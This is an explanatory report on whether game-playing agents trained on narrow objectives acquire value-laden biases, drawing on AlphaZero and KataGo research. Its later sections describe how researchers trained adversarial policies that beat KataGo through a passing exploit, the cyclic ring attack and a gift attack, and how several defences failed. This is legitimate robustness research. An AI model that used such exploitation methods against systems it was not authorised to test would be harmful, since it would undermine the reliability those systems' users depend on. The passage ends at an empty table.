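# Do game-playing and other narrow-objective AI agents acquire value-laden biases?

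## What a narrow objective settles and what it leaves open

A narrow-objective agent is a computer system trained to maximise one fixed, well-specified measure, such as games won, points scored or profit earned. Chess and Go programs are familiar examples. Similar methods have since produced software that plays poker, races cars and sets prices, as well as language models that compete in contests. The measures these agents maximise don't include fairness, courtesy or anybody's welfare, so people often assume they are neutral on questions of value.

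The assumption may be wrong, because many different ways of behaving can earn the same score, and the one training produces may suit some people better than others. How serious this is depends on how much of an agent's behaviour the objective determines, which varies a good deal from one game to another.

### How such agents learn

Training produces a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A policy for noughts and crosses might give the centre square a probability of 0.7 on an empty board and divide the remaining 0.3 among the corners. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's numerical settings.

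In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a formula called the reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's network to make actions with good outcomes more probable. In chess, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Developers sometimes add other terms to guide learning or discourage some behaviour, which is called reward shaping. The reward affects the network only during training, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the trained agent would still score highly in situations unlike those it met while learning.

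In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against or alongside current or past copies of itself, so the supply of games is unlimited and the opposition improves as the agent does. But MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that using self-play is a choice about which agents the learner trains with, and the agents it meets later may behave very differently.

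Imitation learning needs no reward at all. Developers collect recorded games and adjust the network until it gives the highest possible probability to the moves that people made. The imitators often play worse than the people they copy, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note of chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. Developers therefore often combine the two methods. They first train an imitation of human play, the anchor policy, and then run reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving it. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues use, the agent maximises

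u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)].

Here u(π) is the expected reward of policy π, τ is the anchor policy, and the sum runs over the available actions a. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes the difference.

If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ). Suppose people in the recorded games went left 90% of the time and right 10%. If both actions earn the same reward, the trained agent also goes left 90% of the time. If right earns one point more and λ is 1, the agent goes right about 23% of the time. If λ is 0.2 instead, it goes right about 94% of the time. Human habit therefore has the most influence where the actions' rewards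 differ least, and the designers decide how much weight it gets relative to reward when they choose λ.

### The case for neutrality

The neutrality assumption is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one side gains whatever the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. One player has a strategy that wins at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that limits its average loss to at most v whatever the first player does. In a balanced game v is zero, so a player with such a strategy cannot lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose each sign with probability one third.

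Sound self-play methods approach this kind of strategy. Bakhtin and colleagues write that, with enough computing power and memory, these methods could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game without human data. A game may have several optimal strategies, but they are interchangeable. When a strategy that secures at least v meets one that concedes at most v, the result must be exactly v, whichever optimal strategies the players learned.

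The rules of a game settle in advance what counts as doing well, and the designer has no competing interests to weigh beyond the contest itself. Two training runs may produce agents with different favourite openings, but if both have reached the optimum, neither agent would score higher by adopting the other's. In noughts and crosses, every opening square leads to a draw under perfect play, so a perfect agent's habit of starting in a corner is a matter of style that doesn't affect its results.

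Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) write in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal strategies are interchangeable "at least when considering optimal opponents". But against a careless opponent, one optimal opening may set more traps than another. A designer may also prefer an agent that takes risks to punish weak play over one that guards against the worst case, and the rules of the game do not determine which is the better player.

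### Where the guarantee stops

Sound self-play has no such guarantee once the agent has to work with a partner. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learn from scratch to communicate with their own copies would almost certainly not arrive at English, so they would be useless partners for an English speaker, however much computing power was used to train them. A convention works because partners share it, and a different one would often have worked as well.

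With a third player, the guarantee can fail in a different way, because an equilibrium strategy that was safe with an agent's training partners can be unsafe with other players. MacQueen and Wright construct a game in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. A successful attack moves a fixed amount, β, from victim to attacker. Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, so that their gains and losses cancel out. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each wins β and player 0 loses 2β without having changed its strategy.

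Agents can still play well without a general theoretical guarantee, as self-play programs did when they beat professionals at poker with several players. MacQueen and Wright argue that the strategies these programs reach make the game behave much like a collection of separate two-player contests. They support this explanation with experiments on Leduc poker, a small version of the game. Other games with many players may not have that structure.

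The remaining gap exists even in two-player zero-sum games, because real training doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. One standard convergence result that Bakhtin and colleagues cite assumes that the agent visits every state of the game infinitely often. No training run can do this in chess or Go, so the network has to generalize from the positions it visited to the vast majority that it did not, and it may generalize badly. Researchers measure the resulting weakness as exploitability, the amount that an opponent trained specifically against the agent can win from it.

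### Two players, two buttons

A very small game shows how an objective can leave a choice open. Two players each press left or right without seeing what the other does, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. If the first presses left with probability p and the second with probability q, their expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Two policies reach the maximum of 1: both always press left, or both always press right. The objective ranks them equally.

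In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself as its partner. Its expected score changes with p at a rate of 2q − 1, which is positive when the partner leans left and negative when it leans right. Because the partner is a copy, any slight initial lean grows. A run that starts at 0.51 drifts to always-left, and a run that starts at 0.49 drifts to always-right. A random number, the seed, sets the starting point, so about half of all training runs end with each convention. Every agent scores 1 with its own copy, but agents from separate runs, when paired in a test known as cross-play, match only half the time, which is no better than choosing at random.

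Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ran a version with ten levers. Nine pay 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. Their self-play agents settled on one of the nine, scored the full point in training and then failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other runs. Two players who each pick independently at random among the nine score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains each agent with a partner whose view of the game is randomly relabelled. Since the agents then can't tell the nine equal levers apart, they learn to pull the tenth, and they earn 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point to another reasonable design, in which an agent trained to be the best partner for a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine.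 So the behaviour depends on the training method as well as the seed.

A better method does not always remove the arbitrary element either. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play can have several incompatible best solutions, and that agents then need a shared rule for breaking ties. The rule works, but its users have to agree on it beforehand, and other-play was meant to avoid that kind of prior agreement.

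Researchers still use these games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has language models play repeated lever games and shuffles the lever numbers separately for each player. Without the shuffle, the agents could coordinate on the numbering, for example by both choosing lever 1, and the game would measure habits the models already had.

### When a tendency is value-laden

A lever-pulling program's preference for lever 4 harms nobody, but an equally arbitrary preference can do harm on a road. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each self-play training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

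In a variant of the button game, matching on left gives the first player a reward of 2 and the second player 1, and matching on right gives the reverse. The total is 3 either way, so when training uses only the total, the random seed still determines which side is chosen, but each player now prefers a different side. Averaged over many runs, the method treats the players equally, but a company that deploys a single run gives the same player the larger reward every time.

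This report uses "value-laden bias" to mean a systematic tendency that the task does not force and that favours some people's interests or one side of a contested judgement. The task does not force a tendency if another training run or another reasonable design could have turned out differently. A design is reasonable if competent developers might have chosen it for the same task and it would do about as well by the stated measure. The people whose interests depend on the difference may be players, partners, customers, or bystanders who never use the system.

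A habit counts as a value-laden bias only if competent programs could differ on it and it affects someone's interests. Opening in the corner at noughts and crosses meets only the first condition, so it is a style. Lowering an opponent's score at chess meets only the second, since any competent program would do the same. Whether a habit meets both conditions can also change with deployment. For example, a tendency to go left or right may affect no one in a simulation but put people at risk in a vehicle.

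Tendencies of this kind have four main sources, which researchers detect with different experiments. The first is choices that the objective leaves open, like the two buttons. Researchers can detect the resulting tendencies by repeating the training with new seeds and comparing the results. The second is situations that never occur in training, where the network's behaviour is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. Repeating the training may not expose these tendencies, because every run may share the same weakness, so researchers search for unusual positions or train an opponent to find them. The third is designers' decisions, such as the reward terms, the choice of training partners and the size of λ. Researchers can test the effect of a decision by changing it and keeping everything else the same. The fourth is human data, whose influence researchers can measure by training without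 it or with records from different people.

The sources often combine. For example, adding an anchor policy to the button game is a design decision that lets the habits of recorded players determine a choice the objective left open. If those players mostly pressed left, separately trained agents will tend to press left too. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the task forced a behaviour.

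### The philosophical dispute over neutrality

Philosophers debated whether technology can carry values long before anyone trained a game-playing network. Heyndels observes that explicit defences of the view that technology is value-neutral are uncommon, and that the clear exception is Joseph Pitt, who argued for it at length in 2014. Pitt grants that people build things with ends in mind. But he holds that values are what motivates human action, so they belong to people rather than objects, and that nobody has shown what observable feature of an object would count as a value inside it.

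Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, defends the opposite view. His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he says the planner Robert Moses specified to keep buses, and the poor and Black passengers who rode them, from reaching the beaches. Other scholars dispute that history, and the example depends on one man's intentions. Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because, as far as he knew, nobody had planned the results. The machine cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from around 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

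The tomato harvester met a narrow objective, which was to lower the cost of a ton of tomatoes. Winner adds that people still have decisions to make about a technology after they agree to build it. Electronic sorters were later added to the harvester, and they again changed who gained and who lost. Winner's point is close to the question about other reasonable designs, and it does not assume that the machine has values of its own. It also partly meets Pitt's demand for something observable, since one can compare two designs and see who does better under each.

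Another argument is that technical work itself involves value judgements. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extends this point to earlier stages of research. For a given animal test of whether dioxins cause cancer, a stricter threshold for statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and a looser one does the reverse, so choosing a threshold means weighing one group's losses against another's.

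Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner had already argued against this reply that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, considers Rudner's argument "rightly criticized" and rebuilds it on practical grounds, using how scientists have to communicate with policy makers.

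In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson applies these arguments to machine learning. Data never determine a single conclusion about new cases, so every learning program relies on further assumptions. Johnson argues that engineers cannot justify their choice of assumptions without drawing on social or ethical considerations at some point. How much error is tolerable also depends on what the program is used for. A program that recognises human shapes with 70% accuracy is good enough for switching on office lights but not for a self-driving car.

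Johnson's conclusion covers programs that replace or supplement human decisions, and explicitly excludes imagined algorithms "wholly divorced from human endeavors". A Go program that plays only against itself on a company's servers nearly fits that exception, but it fits less well when people study its games, use it as a partner or pay for its advice. Whether a narrow-objective agent is value-laden in Johnson's sense therefore depends partly on how people use it.

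Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some of this reasoning is hasty, because an engineer can fill the gap between data and conclusion with a belief about the subject instead of a social value. Such a belief, for example that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, aims at getting the answer right. Sterkenburg still agrees that value judgements enter the design of real systems, because practical constraints force engineers to make choices that such beliefs cannot settle. Sterkenburg attributes these judgements to the engineers and doubts that talk of the algorithm's own choices means much.

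That is a sensible place to put responsibility, and it is compatible with the definition of value-laden bias above, which refers only to what an agent does and whom this affects. The view fits reward terms and anchor policies well, because somebody decided on them. It fits the button game less well, because no engineer preferred left over right and the convention came from a random number. But the engineers did choose a method that left the convention to chance, and they chose a single run to deploy. They can be asked to answer for those decisions when a partner or a bystander has something to lose by the result.

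## AlphaZero: preferences formed without human games

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so if a narrow objective ever makes an agent neutral, it should do so here. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a good test because it learned chess without any human games. Any preferences it has must come from the rules, its designers' choices or chance.

### Learning from the rules alone

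AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here s is the board position and θ stands for the network's adjustable settings. The output p gives each move a probability, and v estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

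These first estimates are rough, so the program refines them with Monte Carlo tree search before it moves. The search tries hundreds of continuations from the current position. At each turn it favours moves that have a high network probability, have led to good positions so far and have had few visits. When the search ends, the share of visits each move received gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because the search accounts for the opponent's replies.

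Training starts from random settings. The program plays itself, choosing both sides' moves from π. The result of each game, z, is on the same scale as v, with 0 for a draw. The training algorithm then adjusts θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network misjudged the result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the settings small, which helps the network generalize. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which produce better training data, and the cycle repeats.

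The formula contains no term for speed, style or the number of pieces left on the board. Within four hours of training, AlphaZero was outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues also found that, during self-play, AlphaZero had arrived at all twelve of the most common openings in an online database of human games. Much of what people know about openings therefore seems to come from the game and not just from tradition.

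### Looking for human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for ideas that chess players would recognise. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. The main body of the network has 20 layers, and each layer passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next. For each layer, McGrath and colleagues built probes, which are simple formulas that try to predict a human concept from the activations z:

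g(z) = w · z + b.

A concept might be whether a player still has both bishops, or Stockfish's score for king safety. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on 30,000 others. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so the probe had to rely on information already present in the layer instead of computing the concept itself. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board, to see what the network had added, and to random numbers, to check that the method could not fit just anything.

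Many concepts were readable in this way. A probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did badly early in training, but after 64,000 steps, when applied to the tenth layer or later, it explained more than three quarters of the variation in that evaluation. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way.

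They also measured how much the network's estimate v depends on each type of piece by predicting v from the difference in the two players' piece counts. The weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, which are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. People arrived at the same values through centuries of play. Their learning had little in common with AlphaZero's except the rules, which suggests that the values come from the game itself.

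McGrath and colleagues discuss the limits of probing. A successful probe shows that a layer's activations carry information correlated with a concept, but the network may not use that information to choose moves. When a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a simple weighted sum cannot extract. Some of the largest errors came from using Stockfish as the standard. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often without giving up anything in return. Stockfish's evaluation formula does not need to account for all such imminent captures, because its search looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged.

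A more basic problem is that researchers can only probe for concepts they already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a bias, since studying a machine through human concepts can only reveal what it has in common with people. The positions in McGrath and colleagues' tests also came from human games, so the probes provide little evidence about positions that people rarely reach. McGrath and colleagues' study is good evidence that AlphaZero learned a lot of familiar chess, but it could easily have missed preferences that no human player has named.

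### Four runs and one opening

McGrath and colleagues also examined the network's behaviour, starting with White's first move. They measured how widely the network spread its probabilities across moves using entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero if one move is certain and highest if all moves are equally likely. White has 20 legal first moves, so an untrained network starts at log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, entropy in three runs with different seeds had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, about the same as for an even choice among seven or eight moves.

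Human players started with one habitual first move and slowly found alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started with no habits and narrowed its choices by discarding bad moves. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, almost everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play. The final figures for humans and AlphaZero are harder to compare, because AlphaZero's training games include deliberate randomness that keeps some probability on every first move.

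The runs agreed on the broad outline but could differ sharply on particular moves. The clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which both players advance their king's pawns and bring out a knight, and White then attacks Black's knight with a bishop (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, which brings out the other knight, and the more traditional 3...a6, a pawn move that challenges the bishop. McGrath and colleagues report the probabilities that the network gave to Black's replies after a million steps in each of four runs that differed only in their seed.

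| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

In all four runs, the network put about 94% of its probability on the same two moves, so training reliably identified the good replies. Its favourite of the two depended on the seed, which shows that a strong preference in one run need not appear in the next. These are probabilities before any search, and they may not match how often each version would play each move. Four runs are also too few to estimate how often training would lead to the Berlin.

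McGrath and colleagues don't find the split very surprising, since in chess theory there is little to choose between the two replies. The way the search works suggests why a run would still end up strongly favouring one of them. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, a Go program that learns in much the same way and that opponents have since found ways to exploit. At each step its search picks the move c with the highest value of

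V(c) + C · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average result found so far after move c, P(c) is the network's probability for that move, N(c) is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits to all moves and C is a constant. Wu notes that when V is the same for every move, the visits end up roughly proportional to P. So if the network gives the Berlin 60% and the pawn move 40%, and the two look equally good, the search will divide its visits about 60 to 40. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those same proportions. This doesn't restore an even split, and a small, temporary difference in the estimated values can make the split more uneven. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

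This resembles the button game, in which a slight initial preference determined which button an agent would press. But mismatched agents in the button game score nothing, whereas a version of AlphaZero that plays the Berlin isn't penalized for meeting one that prefers the pawn move. Neither choice noticeably helps or hurts the opponent. The preference is a style by the definition used here, because another run could have produced a different one and nobody's interests depend on it.

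Treating a single AlphaZero run as an authority could still be misleading. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik adopted it at the highest level and it became fashionable. Someone might have concluded that the old view was a human prejudice if they saw only run 2, or that it was right if they saw only run 1.

### Different rules, different chess

People choose the rules of a game, and AlphaZero can be used to study the effects of changing them. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on nine altered versions of chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. One version forbids castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns. In another, called Torpedo, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. A third counts stalemate, a draw in modern chess, as a win for the player who forces it. Stalemate was also a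 win in shatranj, an ancestor of modern chess.

With the same training method, AlphaZero played differently when the rules of chess changed. In a version where pawns can only move one square at a time, for example, Black can place a knight on a square where it would normally be vulnerable, because White's pawn now needs two moves to attack it. Tomašev and colleagues also found that the pieces' relative values vary between versions. The familiar values are therefore specific to the standard rules, and a program trained on other rules would learn different ones.

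A few of the differences are large enough to affect players. When AlphaZero played itself at one minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess and 54.0% in Torpedo, counting a draw as half a win. Differences in favourite openings between versions could be partly due to the seed, as in the Ruy Lopez, but an average over 1,000 games from varied openings is less sensitive to it. If a tournament adopted Torpedo, the player with White would probably gain an advantage.

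Players and spectators may also care about how often games end in draws. Tomašev and colleagues cite the falling number of decisive games in professional chess as one reason for interest in new rules. They report that 89% of games were decisive at the first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020. An organiser who chooses the rules is therefore judging what kind of game people should have. AlphaZero's style reflects that judgement, although the program was trained only to win.

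### Winning and winning by more

The definition of success can also vary when the rules stay fixed. A game of Go ends with a score, and the player with more points wins. AlphaGo Zero (AlphaZero's predecessor) and the programs modelled on it received the same reward for winning by half a point as by fifty. Once such a program is safely ahead, many moves lead to the same reward, including some that give away points. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason these programs play weak moves at the end of games.

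Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a longer preprint of the 2025 study, that AlphaZero's training does not penalize slow wins. AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slow strategic win, whereas a grandmaster with an advantage will often simplify the position to finish quickly and avoid mistakes. They also suggest that AlphaZero has no reason to set traps because it learns only by playing against itself. People in a drawn position may complicate it in the hope of an error, even if their move is slightly worse against a perfect opponent.

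Pasqualini and colleagues tried the opposite reward, training a Go program on a small 9×9 board with the final score difference as its only target. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, although it had held a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions where it could have won narrowly, it repeatedly played for a bigger lead and attacked so recklessly that it lost.

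A simple gamble shows why such a reward might have this effect. Suppose a player can take a certain one-point win or try for a 19-point win, losing by one point if the attempt fails. A program that counts only wins should take the certain win, but one that maximises its average score should gamble whenever the chance of success is above 10%, where the gamble's average result is also one point. The style may also be partly due to the program's general weakness, since it stopped improving well below the level of a comparable program trained to win.

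Wu's KataGo uses a compromise. If x is the final score difference, its search maximises the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part rewards a better score, but only up to a limit, because the arctan curve flattens out. The width of the board is b, and x₀ is the score the network expects at the start of the search. The program therefore gains most from improvements near that score. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

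On a 19×19 board, with c at 0.4 and x₀ at zero, a one-point win is worth about 1.01 and a 19-point win is worth 1.2. KataGo should take the gamble only if its chance of success is above about 92%. It will accept a small risk of losing to win by more, but a much smaller risk than a program that maximises the score alone would accept.

Wu says the extra term is meant to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. People who study their endgames with a program need to know which moves lose points, even when they don't change the winner. A program trained only to win can give them poor advice while doing exactly what its training rewards.

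The score term is closer to a value-laden bias than the choice of reply in the Ruy Lopez. Competent developers have built strong programs with and without one, and the choice can leave people who learn from those programs better or worse off. The effect is still mild, because the term helps students and does little harm to anyone else, though opponents may lose by more. It also came from an explicit decision about whom the program should serve, so Wu can explain and defend it in a way that wasn't possible for run 2's preference for the Berlin.

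### When people learn from engines

People who never play against a program can still pick up its preferences, because professionals study with engines and copy their moves. Researchers have measured this most closely in Go. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved the most. Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to such programs with players in the Korean army, who did not, and found no significant improvement among the soldiers. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the other players' improvement.

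*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also reports that agreement between players' moves and the programs' moves has increased steeply since 2017. Copying does not necessarily make play more uniform. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that after the programs arrived, new moves tended to go together with better decisions, which suggests that players were also using the programs to find their own ideas.

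AI's effect on the first moves of human Go games seems to have been small. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest and brief disruption. Openings have become less diverse in recent years, but the professional community has meanwhile merged from many small groups into a few large ones, so AI may not be the reason. Beheim's measures cover only the first two moves of each game and could miss changes later in the game.

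Schut and colleagues tried to teach people AlphaZero's preferences directly. They compared lines of play that its search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's activations that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero learn and fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. In one position that illustrates such a pattern, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

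Four leading grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same patterns. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the largest gain was five puzzles and the smallest was one. No comparison group attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second round.

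An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the grandmasters moved towards the program's choices. This is an improvement only where those choices are better than the alternatives. They probably are in many of the positions, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But the Ruy Lopez results show that a training run can also strongly favour one of two equally good moves. The tests that Schut and colleagues used to select their patterns don't rule this out, because a pattern can be new to people and easy for another network to learn even if it wouldn't emerge in a second run.

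If many players study with the same released network, its accidental preference for one of two equally good moves could become standard opening theory. Players who had specialised in the other move would then have to prepare against a more popular line. This would be a small loss, and there is little sign so far that it has happened. Developers could reduce the risk cheaply by training a second network from another seed and telling users where the two disagree.

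## KataGo: weaknesses learned from playing only itself

Training a second network from another seed can expose an accidental preference but not a mistake that both networks make, and strong Go programs share at least one such mistake. KataGo normally plays better than any person, yet opponents that play Go very badly can beat it almost every game. Researchers suspect this happens because KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself.

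### How a self-play agent models its opponent

A program that looks ahead has to predict its opponent's replies. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a self-play agent makes these predictions with its own network. This is sensible during training, when the opponent is a copy of the agent, but it can become a weakness against an opponent that plays differently.

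The network's predictions affect which moves KataGo's search examines. The search divides its visits among equally promising replies roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, so a reply with a probability of 0.001 gets only about four visits in 4,000. An opponent who keeps choosing such replies can steer the game into positions that KataGo has barely searched and rarely encountered in training, where the network's estimate of who is winning may be badly wrong.

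For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability that such weaknesses create is

max_ρ u(ρ, π) − v.

Here u(ρ, π) is the average reward that opponent ρ earns against π, and v is the average that the opponent could secure against perfect play. The maximum runs over every possible opponent, so researchers can calculate it exactly only in small games, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent they find gives a lower bound on the maximum, because the best possible opponent must do at least as well.

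### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker with nearly the same method that produced KataGo, but they replaced self-play with "victim-play", in which the attacker plays against a copy of KataGo that does not learn. The attacker trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

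An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Later they also increased the amount of search KataGo could do.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker learned to induce KataGo to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a very different strategy, the cyclic attack.

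In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of its own. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it reacted in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% and plays elsewhere. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

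The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker's average score was about 0.95. If the players take each colour equally often, v is zero by symmetry, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. More search helped KataGo only a little. When it used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

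Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which no amateur could normally do, but it loses to human amateurs. Its strategy works because it is tailored to KataGo's mistakes.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

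Programs from different developers make the same error, whereas runs of the same program, AlphaZero, disagreed on how to reply to the Ruy Lopez. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without any training against them. Those rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should win almost none.

### Three attempted defences

Go ought to be a good game for fixing such a problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, note that the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has a limited choice of legal moves each turn, and training already consists of contests between opponents. The attack is also well understood, and people can easily teach novices to defend against it. The team tested three ways to teach a program to do the same.

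The first defence was training on attack positions. David Wu, KataGo's developer, had been doing this since December 2022, at first starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but its win rate rose from 0% to 92% after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against a network trained with this defence. The extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another attacker found a new "gift attack", which does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

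The second defence was nine rounds of training, each producing a new defender and a new attacker. In every round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker against the improved defender. Each defender soon learned to beat the attacker it had trained with in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the next attacker usually found another version of the cyclic attack. People see only subtle differences between these versions and find them about equally difficult to stop.

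The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. At 32,768 visits it played about as well as the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

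New attackers beat all three kinds of defended program. The table gives their win rates at different amounts of search.

| Defence | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
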